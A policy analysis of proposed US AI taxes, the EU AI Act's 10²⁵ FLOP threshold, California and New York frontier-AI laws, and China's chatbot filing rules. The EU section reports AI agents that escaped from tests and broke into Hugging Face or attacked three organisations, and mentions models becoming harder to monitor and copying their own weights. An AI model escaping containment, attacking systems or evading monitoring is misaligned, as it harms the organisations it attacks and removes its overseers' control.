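Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August. It would tax large companies that develop, modify or sell access to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. Each year a company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, gives them as

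token amount = 2% × market value of the tokens processed

revenue amount = 3% × (payments for AI services + certain transactions with related companies)

Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens. The token amount is 20 cents and the revenue amount is 30 cents, so the company owes the larger amount, 30 cents. A company that sells everything at the market price therefore pays a 3% tax on sales. The token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if the company gave many tokens away, sold them at a steep discount or used them itself.

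It is unclear whether a company's own use would be taxed. PolicyRisk refers to tokens "processed", while Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to tokens that companies "sell". The table assumes that internal use is taxed and that the company sells $10 billion of tokens a year.

| Market value of tokens used internally | Token amount | Revenue amount | Tax owed |
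|---|---|---|---|
| none | $200 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| $3 billion | $260 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| $5 billion | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| $8 billion | $360 million | $300 million | $360 million |

Even on this reading, the first $5 billion of internal use is untaxed. The company then pays 2% on each further token, whether it sells the token or uses it for research. If only sold tokens count, internal research is never taxed.

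The rates rise with unemployment because Casar wants the jobs programme to grow when people need it. The 2% and 3% rates apply while U-4, which counts the officially unemployed and people who have given up looking for work, is at 5% or less. U-4 rises in any recession, so a banking crisis could raise the tax on AI, but a dangerous jump in capabilities would not change it if nobody lost their job. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

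The bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the company that deploys the model pays the tax, and only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes and nonprofits to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time (at least 30 hours a week), with health coverage and paid leave.

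The House referred the bill to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Three other Democrats had sponsored it by late August. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so Casar will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Kelly's 10-kilobyte unit

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September. It would impose three taxes on the largest technology companies: on digital advertising revenue, on AI use measured by the data generated, and on AI firms' "excess profits". Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that the bill had no cosponsors when it was introduced and that Kelly's office did not reply when asked how much the taxes would raise.

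The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and pay it back over time. The fund would support worker training and small businesses, and the bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. Union leaders and former officials back the bill in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). One of them, former White House digital chief Jason Goldman, likes that the industry would pay, so the cost wouldn't fall on workers alone.

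The bill taxes AI use by the unit of "computational processing" but defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data. This is a strange choice because kilobytes measure the size of a file, which indicates very little about the computation used to produce it. Leahey (2026), who writes about tax, also lists this definition among the bill's odd choices.

A company would owe the same tax on 10 kilobytes of text from a model with 8 billion parameters as from one with 800 billion, though the larger model would use about a hundred times the computation. Plain English text takes about one byte per character, so 10 kilobytes is around 1,700 words, or 2,500 tokens. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the smaller model would need 4 × 10¹³ FLOP to write the text and the larger would need 4 × 10¹⁵.

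The problem is worse for images. An uncompressed image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 3.1 megabytes, or 315 units. Compressed, it might take 300 kilobytes, or 30 units, so a company could cut its tax by nine-tenths by changing the file format. Because the tax depends on generated data, a company whose model reads a thousand-page contract and answers "no" would be taxed on only two bytes.

A tax defined this way could still raise money, since companies that generate more data generally do more business. But it would be a poor way to restrain compute, because it would fall heavily on a video generator that uses little compute and hardly at all on a reasoning model that uses a lot.

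### Where the two bills sit among 34 taxes

The US could tax AI in many other ways. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts them by what the government would tax and who would pay. It recommends no single approach, though Ramzanali has publicly supported Casar's bill.

| What is taxed | Who pays | Number of options | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
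| Data centres | operators, owners, investors, cloud providers | 10 | electricity tax, cloud computing tax |
| Chips | data-centre operators, chip importers and exporters | 2 | equipment tax, chip tariff or export fee |
| Data | model makers, platforms, data brokers | 3 | data tax, data broker tax |
| AI companies and products | AI companies and business users | 10 | revenue tax, token tax, windfall profits tax |
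| Automation | employers | 4 | robot tax, layoff tax |
| General tax reform | businesses, investors, wealthy people, heirs | 5 | value-added tax, higher capital gains tax |

Both bills belong in the fourth row. Casar's bill combines a token tax with a revenue tax, and Kelly's combines something close to a token tax with taxes on advertising and on unusually high profits.

None of the taxes in that row is based on how much compute a company uses for training. Taxes on data centres and chips still apply to training, because the company pays them whatever the chips are doing. Representative Andrea Salinas, for example, has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres larger than one megawatt. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the tax would add about 1.4 cents to an hour of chip time that rents for about $2.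 This increase of only about 0.7% would be the same whether the chip was running experiments or serving customers.

In October 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, published its own survey, *Taxing artificial intelligence*, by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur. Two months earlier, Patel and Tracy Gordon had complained in a Tax Policy Center article that lawmakers were choosing a tax before deciding what it was for. They have a point about these bills, because a tax meant to compensate workers should fall on companies that profit from replacing them, while one meant to slow dangerous research should fall on the research, even if the company has earned nothing from it.

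### What a tax on sales does to training

A tax on sales can reduce training by leaving the company with less money for the next model. It can also increase training, because it makes selling less attractive compared with research.

The loss of money is easier to estimate. If Casar's tax took 3% of a company's revenue and the company cut its training budget by the same percentage, the formula for a one-off cut gives a delay of ln(1/0.97)/ln(4) years, or eight days, at fourfold annual growth. If the company took the whole tax out of a research budget half as large as its revenue, the delay would be 16 days. Even these figures may be too high, because investors could cover a small tax. They already pay for part of the spending at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Ramzanali notes are all unprofitable.

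The tax could also have the opposite effect, by leading companies to move chips from serving customers to research. Suppose a chip-hour serving customers earns $10, or $9.70 after a 3% tax. Because of the tax, a company that values an experiment at $9.80 per chip-hour would run it instead of selling the time to customers. Few experiments fall within that 30-cent gap. A 30% tax would widen the gap to $3 and, if it applied only to sales, might noticeably increase research in the short run. Counting internal tokens would narrow the gap, but only for a company whose internal use is large enough to make the token-based amount the higher of the two.

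Anthropic might be such a company. By its own estimate, it used less than a third of its compute for customers in the first half of 2026. But much of the rest went to training and experiments, and a law would have to specify whether the tokens a model processes during training count as use.

Casar's earlier plan, *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), came closer to taxing training. It proposed measuring both tokens and "the underlying computing power used to train and use AI models", to stop companies from manipulating token counts. The bill that followed ten weeks later uses token value and payments in its formulas instead. This makes the tax simpler but removes the part that would have covered research.

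### Raising money or slowing AI

Casar calls slower AI adoption by big companies "a feature as much as a bug", because it would give workers more time to adapt. However, his jobs programme depends on revenue from AI use.

How far these aims conflict depends on how customers respond to higher prices. Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If use falls according to a constant elasticity and the seller adds the whole tax t to its price, then for every $100 of sales before the tax

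revenue = $100 × t × (1 + t)^(−ε)

Nobody knows ε for AI services. The table uses a value of 2 as an illustration.

| Tax rate | Fall in AI use | Revenue per $100 of earlier sales |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | $2.80 |
| 30% | 41% | $17.80 |
| 100% | 75% | $25.00 |
| 300% | 94% | $18.80 |

Up to 100%, a higher tax rate both raises more revenue and slows AI more. Above 100%, the two goals conflict, because a higher rate still slows AI but reduces revenue. With an elasticity of one half, revenue would instead keep rising with the rate. A 100% tax would then raise about $71 for the jobs programme but reduce AI use by only 29%, less than supporters of a slowdown would want.

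At Casar's starting rates the conflict is mostly theoretical, because the tax is too small to do much of either. A 3% tax on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $3 billion. If each job with benefits cost $60,000 a year, this would pay for 50,000 jobs, whereas the New Deal programme that inspired the bill employed millions. Thomson Reuters reports that Patel and Gordon expect an AI tax to slow adoption without necessarily raising enough to help with the national debt. They would prefer to reform capital taxes in general, since AI's gains will probably go mostly to its owners.

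Supporters reply that revenue from the tax can grow with job losses. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in Casar's announcement that the tax will raise little if AI replaces few workers, and that the country will need the money if it replaces many. This is a reasonable argument for setting up the tax early, but it is weaker if companies replace expensive workers with cheap AI, because AI sales could then stay modest while job losses were large.

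Bill Gates has a different reason for wanting taxes on tokens and robots. He thinks the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. He also worries that public revenue would fall if fewer people earned wages. Ramzanali cites an estimate that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour.

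The starting rates would barely change the incentive Gates describes. An American employer pays 7.65% of most wages in payroll tax, or $4,590 for a worker who earns $60,000. Casar's tax on a $10,000 AI service that could do the same job would be $300. The rate would have to reach about 46% for the tax on the service to match the payroll tax on the worker.

### Who would actually pay

Both sponsors want the industry to pay. The law can specify who sends the money to the Treasury, but who bears the cost depends on market conditions. If providers can easily add capacity, competition keeps their prices near cost, so they will pass most of a tax on to customers. If chips are scarce, prices are already as high as customers will pay, so providers have to absorb most of the tax. Anthropic's statement that demand has historically exceeded its capacity suggests that AI companies would bear much of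 the cost at first. Customers would bear more as capacity caught up with demand.

A tax passed on to customers will first eliminate the uses that were barely worth paying for. A law firm that saves $60,000 with a $10,000 service won't cancel it over a $300 tax, but a charity translating leaflets on a fixed budget might translate fewer of them. The tax can end useful applications while the most profitable job replacements continue, which is nearly the reverse of what Casar intends. His earlier plan to charge big corporations a higher rate than individual users would have reduced this effect.

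Critics make broader versions of the same complaint. ITIF argues that taxing compute delays the benefits of automation, and this argument also applies to a tax on AI use. The Bloomberg editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) accepts that AI may disrupt millions of jobs but argues that "trying to hold back the tide is the wrong answer." Neither is a strong argument against a 3% tax, since governments tax many useful things at higher rates. Both become stronger if rising unemployment pushes the rate up.

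The Tax Foundation, which generally favours lower taxes on investment, warns that higher taxes on data centres may drive AI investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute expects that blocking data centres would send jobs and tax revenue abroad. Both were writing about data centres, whereas a tax on AI sold to American customers would apply wherever the chips were, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving the chips to Canada. Lincicome also predicts that companies would build in the United States even without subsidies because demand is so strong, which suggests that a small tax wouldn't drive them away.

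Companies could instead move the customer's side of the transaction abroad. A multinational bank, for example, might buy AI through its London office and let its New York staff use it. Taxing American companies' foreign sales as well would put those companies at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Most countries with a value-added tax avoid this problem by exempting exports and taxing imports, and a token tax could do the same.

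Casar responds to worries about competition with China by saying he doesn't want a "race to the bottom" in which workers in both countries lose. This states his priorities more than it addresses the worry, but the tax is only 3%, so he hardly needs a stronger answer.

### Counting tokens

Casar points out that AI companies already record token use to bill their customers. This makes ordinary sales easy to tax. An auditor can compare the declared revenue with invoices and bank records, and a company that hid sales from the tax authority would also have to hide them from its investors.

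Tokens that nobody buys are much harder to tax. The tax depends on their market value, and tokens from an unreleased model have no market price. The company could argue that its internal research model is worth no more per token than its cheapest product. The authority could use the price of the company's best public model, but that price would be too low if the internal model is better. The tax is therefore hardest to calculate for the AI systems that do frontier research.

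A flat charge per token would avoid this valuation problem. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial providers, Digital Today reports. At 50 cents, the tax would add 5% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million tokens and double the price of one that costs 50 cents. The economist David Friedman replied that a million tokens might be spam or valuable legal analysis, and that providers divide the same text into tokens differently. According to The AI Daily Brief's account of his reply, Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages take 10 to 15 times as many.

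Under a flat charge per token, a company could also redesign its software to use fewer, longer tokens and pay less tax for the same text. Casar's percentage tax largely avoids this, because a token that carries twice as much text would normally sell for about twice the price.

Tom Steyer proposed a token tax while running for governor of California and described the charge as a "fraction of a cent", but gave no number, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Without a unit, that description could fit very different taxes. A tenth of a cent per token would be $1,000 per million tokens, enough to end most commercial use. A tenth of a cent per thousand tokens would be $1 per million.

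Companies could also leave some tokens out of their declarations. Reasoning models write long chains of thought that customers may never see, and an outside auditor who sees only the final answer can't count those tokens. Paper Notes' *Token Taxes* describes a three-stage response. First, cloud providers would count tokens and compare their count with the company's declaration. If the company seemed to under-report, the authority could charge it for the average use of that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil at a standard price. The last stage would give auditors legal access to the computation. The first stage works for a developer that rents its chips, but Google owns its cloud, so it would be checking its own numbers.

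#### Downloaded and foreign models

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines makes no purchase for an auditor to find. Under Casar's bill, it would have to count its own tokens, estimate their value and pay tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. The company could say that the model helped its staff and that later layoffs had other causes, and officials would struggle to prove otherwise. Cuban would exempt open-source models and AI that runs on personal devices. The exemption is easier to administer, but it gives heavy users a reason to switch to untaxed models as the rate rises.

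Taxing the use of foreign AI services is easier when the customer is a business. Countries with a value-added tax often require businesses that buy digital services from abroad to report the tax themselves, and their accounts show the payments. Individual subscribers keep no such accounts, so the tax authority would have to rely on payment companies or on foreign providers registering voluntarily. If a foreign model is free, there is no payment to trace.

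## The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold

The EU's AI Act already regulates AI models by the compute used to train them. Its threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs about $22 million at Denain and Wu's rate. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) in the EU, wherever the company is based.

### From notification to fines

The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the company learns that it will.

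Because companies plan large runs well in advance, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say they should estimate the compute before pretraining starts. The Commission may therefore receive the notice before the model exists. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply.

A company whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is, exceptionally, less capable than its training compute suggests. The burden of proof is on the company, and it can't argue that its safeguards make a capable model harmless. The duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission decides.

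This exemption should become more useful over time, because the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is fixed, while the Commission says that "high-impact" doesn't refer to a fixed level of capability. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's run, was at the frontier in 2023 but is far behind it now, so its developer would have a good case for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its autonomy and the tools it can use.

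Article 55, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, gives developers of models with systemic risk four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Under the guidelines, serious incidents include a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems.

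These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to demand documents, obtain access to models and require corrections. The Commission can also order a model off the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. Models that were already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, but that delay doesn't directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

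### The model report

The Act states the duties in a few lines, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives procedures for meeting them. A company that doesn't sign the code has to prove compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

The law firm BCLP explains that a signatory must send a safety and security model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, before it puts a model on the market. The Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires every signatory to examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards. It must also justify the signatory's view that the remaining risk is acceptable, give the safety margin, and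 list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too. The signatory updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

Such a report is close to a safety case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

Unlike safety approval, the Code leaves the decision to each company, which defines acceptable risk for itself. Measure 4.2, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), has signatories base their "go/no-go decisions" on whether they deem the risks acceptable. The AI Office receives the report but doesn't have to approve it, so sales can begin the same day. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later.

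The AI Office can still find the reasoning inadequate and demand changes, but by then people are using the model. A slow regulator would delay a release under safety approval, whereas under the Act it delays only its own enforcement. The AI Office may well be slow. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

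### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

Euronews (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the list either. The Act binds all these companies if they offer a general-purpose model in the EU.

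Outsiders can learn little from the first model reports, because companies send them to the AI Office in confidence and the Code requires public summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. On enforcement, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the recipients.

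In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests that summer. OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

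*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine under these rules.

The dispute will probably depend on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the law extends that far.

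The guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pretraining run, so the Commission can argue that the duties apply before release. The duties seem to cover the testing of a model that the company later sells, but they might not cover a model that never leaves the laboratory. That would be a serious gap, since the most capable models often exist for months before release.

### Counting the compute

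The general rule in the guidelines is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Developers can estimate it from the chips used or from the size of the model and its data. Inspectors would be able to use the same two methods to check a run under MIRI's treaty. Developers count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and aim for an estimate accurate to within 30%.

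Suppose a company pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. A larger in-house teacher model, with 500 billion parameters, then generates 2 trillion tokens of synthetic text. The company trains the new model on the best quarter of that text. During reinforcement learning, the new model generates 3 trillion tokens of practice attempts and is trained on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six.

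| Activity | Calculation | FLOP | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.2 × 10¹³) | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| Training on the best quarter | 6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10¹¹) | 0.3 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| Writing the practice attempts | 2 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹²) | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| Training on the attempts | 6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹²) | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | yes |
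| Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 45 × 10²⁴ | no |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | assumed | 5 × 10²⁴ | no |

The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company must notify the Commission, although pretraining alone was well below the threshold. The discarded synthetic text counts because the company had to generate all of it to find the best quarter. The guidelines don't mention practice attempts, but the general rule appears to cover them.

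If the company published the synthetic text, it could subtract 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and report 9.9 × 10²⁴ for the same model, just under the threshold. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text.

A bigger omission in the EU rules is the compute used to train the teacher model, so distillation remains a way around the threshold. Aguirre's accounting would include that compute and give the new model about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rules might still apply to the teacher separately, since the guidelines treat some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market if they are essential to a product. It is unclear whether teaching another model qualifies.

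The Commission depends on developers to report all this honestly. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to check the compute figures and test results that companies report.

### The one-third rule

A company that adapts someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission expects few companies to reach this limit, according to its *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP on fine-tuning.

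The modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original model took. If it can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. At Denain and Wu's rate, that much fine-tuning costs about $7 million. If the original model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its developer had said so, the modifier could have spent about $220 million before becoming responsible. A modifier can therefore take on duties because the original developer didn't disclose its compute.

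The rule also leaves a gap just above the threshold. If a company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to another company's open model trained with 8 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵. But the addition is less than a third of the original model's training compute, so the company that made it normally doesn't become the provider of a new model. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative and could decide such a case differently.

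Compute is a poor guide to how fine-tuning affects safety. Someone can remove a model's trained refusals with a tiny fraction of the original training compute. The Commission reasons that a developer can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, but this doesn't address small ones that the developer could foresee and can't prevent once the model is public.

### California's and New York's tests

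California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. It counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's total 2024 spending on final training runs would have paid for at most two models above this threshold.

California's requirements depend on the developer's revenue as well as training compute. Every developer of a model above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. These larger developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries cover some of the activity that the EU's research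 exemption may leave out, but developers don't have to submit the full assessments.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will apply from January 2027. The version the legislature first passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, and included some cheaper distilled models. Amendments agreed with Hochul replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

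| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test | none | $500 million for the heavier duties | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (under the Code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
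| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

None of the three requires approval before training or release. The American penalties alone are too small to deter a leading developer, though a company might care more about being caught breaking its published promises.

The revenue test protects universities and small companies, but revenue has little to do with danger. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, trained a huge model and sold nothing would avoid California's heavier duties until after it started making money, perhaps long after it had built its most dangerous system.

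### Regulating companies by what they spend

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The law would apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research and development passed some amount, such as $1 billion. The company's duties would cover its conduct as a whole, including security, experiments and internal use of unreleased models.

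A spending test fits the way developers use compute better than a per-model threshold does, because it also covers the experiments that take most of their research budgets. It applies whether the company gets a new ability from pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation from a larger model. The regulator also doesn't have to decide when one model ends and the next begins.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would miss companies that achieve a lot with little money. The R&D compute budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai were less than a twentieth of OpenAI's $5 billion, so a $1 billion test would probably have exempted both. The trigger would also miss someone who steals a frontier model. The accounting is manageable because companies already report R&D spending to investors and tax authorities, but the law would have to define which spending is on AI and add up the budgets of related companies.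 Otherwise, a diversified firm like Google could dispute where AI research ends and ordinary software begins.

A regulator could use both criteria. Company spending would trigger duties about security and internal research, and a model's compute or measured abilities would trigger tests of that model. This would also give a company less reason to keep any one model below a limit.

### How well compute predicts danger

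The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP now covers models far behind the frontier. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026) says that Epoch AI's count of models above the threshold had passed 30 by May 2026. The present number is probably much higher, because Epoch AI had already listed more than 30 in June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

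Fewer models exceed the American threshold, but that count is even less certain because companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that at least two models from 2025, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. They forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

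The Commission can change the threshold. An internal note from early 2026 made reviewing it a priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

Raising the threshold would exempt developers who trail the frontier, but it would still miss capable models trained with little compute. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used less than a third of the EU threshold. Algorithmic progress will bring more such models.

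#### Ability from other sources

Pretraining compute was fairly closely linked to ability when developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger, but the link is weaker now. Epoch AI's researchers concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor, because OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. The EU's count includes reinforcement learning, so this doesn't evade the rule, but it means two models with equal totals can differ greatly in ability.

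Distillation weakens the link further, since the student's total omits the teacher's training. The total also excludes longer thinking at inference. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for 99,000 tokens, it uses a hundred times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise fail, with no change in its training compute. Tools have a similar effect. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) found that most of the improvements they surveyed helped as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and some helped as much as a more than twentyfold increase.

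Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Defenders reply that the threshold doesn't have to measure danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend it as an initial filter to select models for closer examination before anyone knows what they can do. The Commission also calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

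This defence works well for models that the filter catches unnecessarily, because their developers can rebut the presumption, but less well for dangerous models that the filter misses. The EU can designate those models individually, but the internal note that LexisNexis describes gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. The Commission also has a small evaluation staff, so it may struggle to find a dangerous small model before users do.

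#### Do companies stop just below the threshold?

A threshold gives companies a reason to stop just short of it, as some firms stay at 49 employees where labour law adds duties at 50. Economists detect this by looking for an excess of cases just below the limit and a shortage just above it. No such pattern in training compute has come to public attention, but one could easily go unnoticed because the data are weak. Companies report their figures to the Commission in confidence, and outsiders' estimates are often off by a factor of two or more. Even an honest report of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could correspond to a true figure of nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵, given the 30% margin.

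The leading developers have little reason to stay below the threshold, because a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP would have trouble competing with their rivals' best products, and the duties cost them little compared with training. Second-tier companies are more likely to try to stay below it. They could publish their synthetic data, rely more on distillation, or use more compute when the model answers instead of training it further. These methods lower the training compute that counts toward the threshold without necessarily making the model less dangerous.

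Some developers may avoid the EU market. Meta's Llama 4 licence withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, though Meta had earlier blamed such restrictions on the unpredictability of European regulation in general. Under the guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU isn't the provider there. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company takes on the provider's duties, even though it didn't train the model and may know little about it.

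## Government checks before release in China and the United States

In China, most companies that offer a chatbot to the public have to wait until a government office accepts their filing, whereas the EU's rules let a company start selling a model on the day it submits its safety report. No American law requires approval before release, but since June 2026 the federal government has in practice decided when some leading models could reach the public.

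### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 covers services open to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot. The provider must assess the service's security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC's provincial office reviews the filing first, and the national office makes the final decision. A company that builds its product on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

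The provider runs most of the tests itself or hires someone to run them. China's cybersecurity standards committee set the pass marks in a 2024 document, TC260-003, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
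| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

The last test stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the model has to give acceptable answers about them.

The first group of risks on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", and most of the others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A 90% pass mark may be high enough for offensive remarks, but it is far too low for help with weapons. A model that gives an unacceptable answer 8% of the time would almost certainly pass. If each attempt is independent, someone who asks such a model for dangerous instructions 50 times has a 98% chance of getting them at least once (1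 − 0.92⁵⁰).

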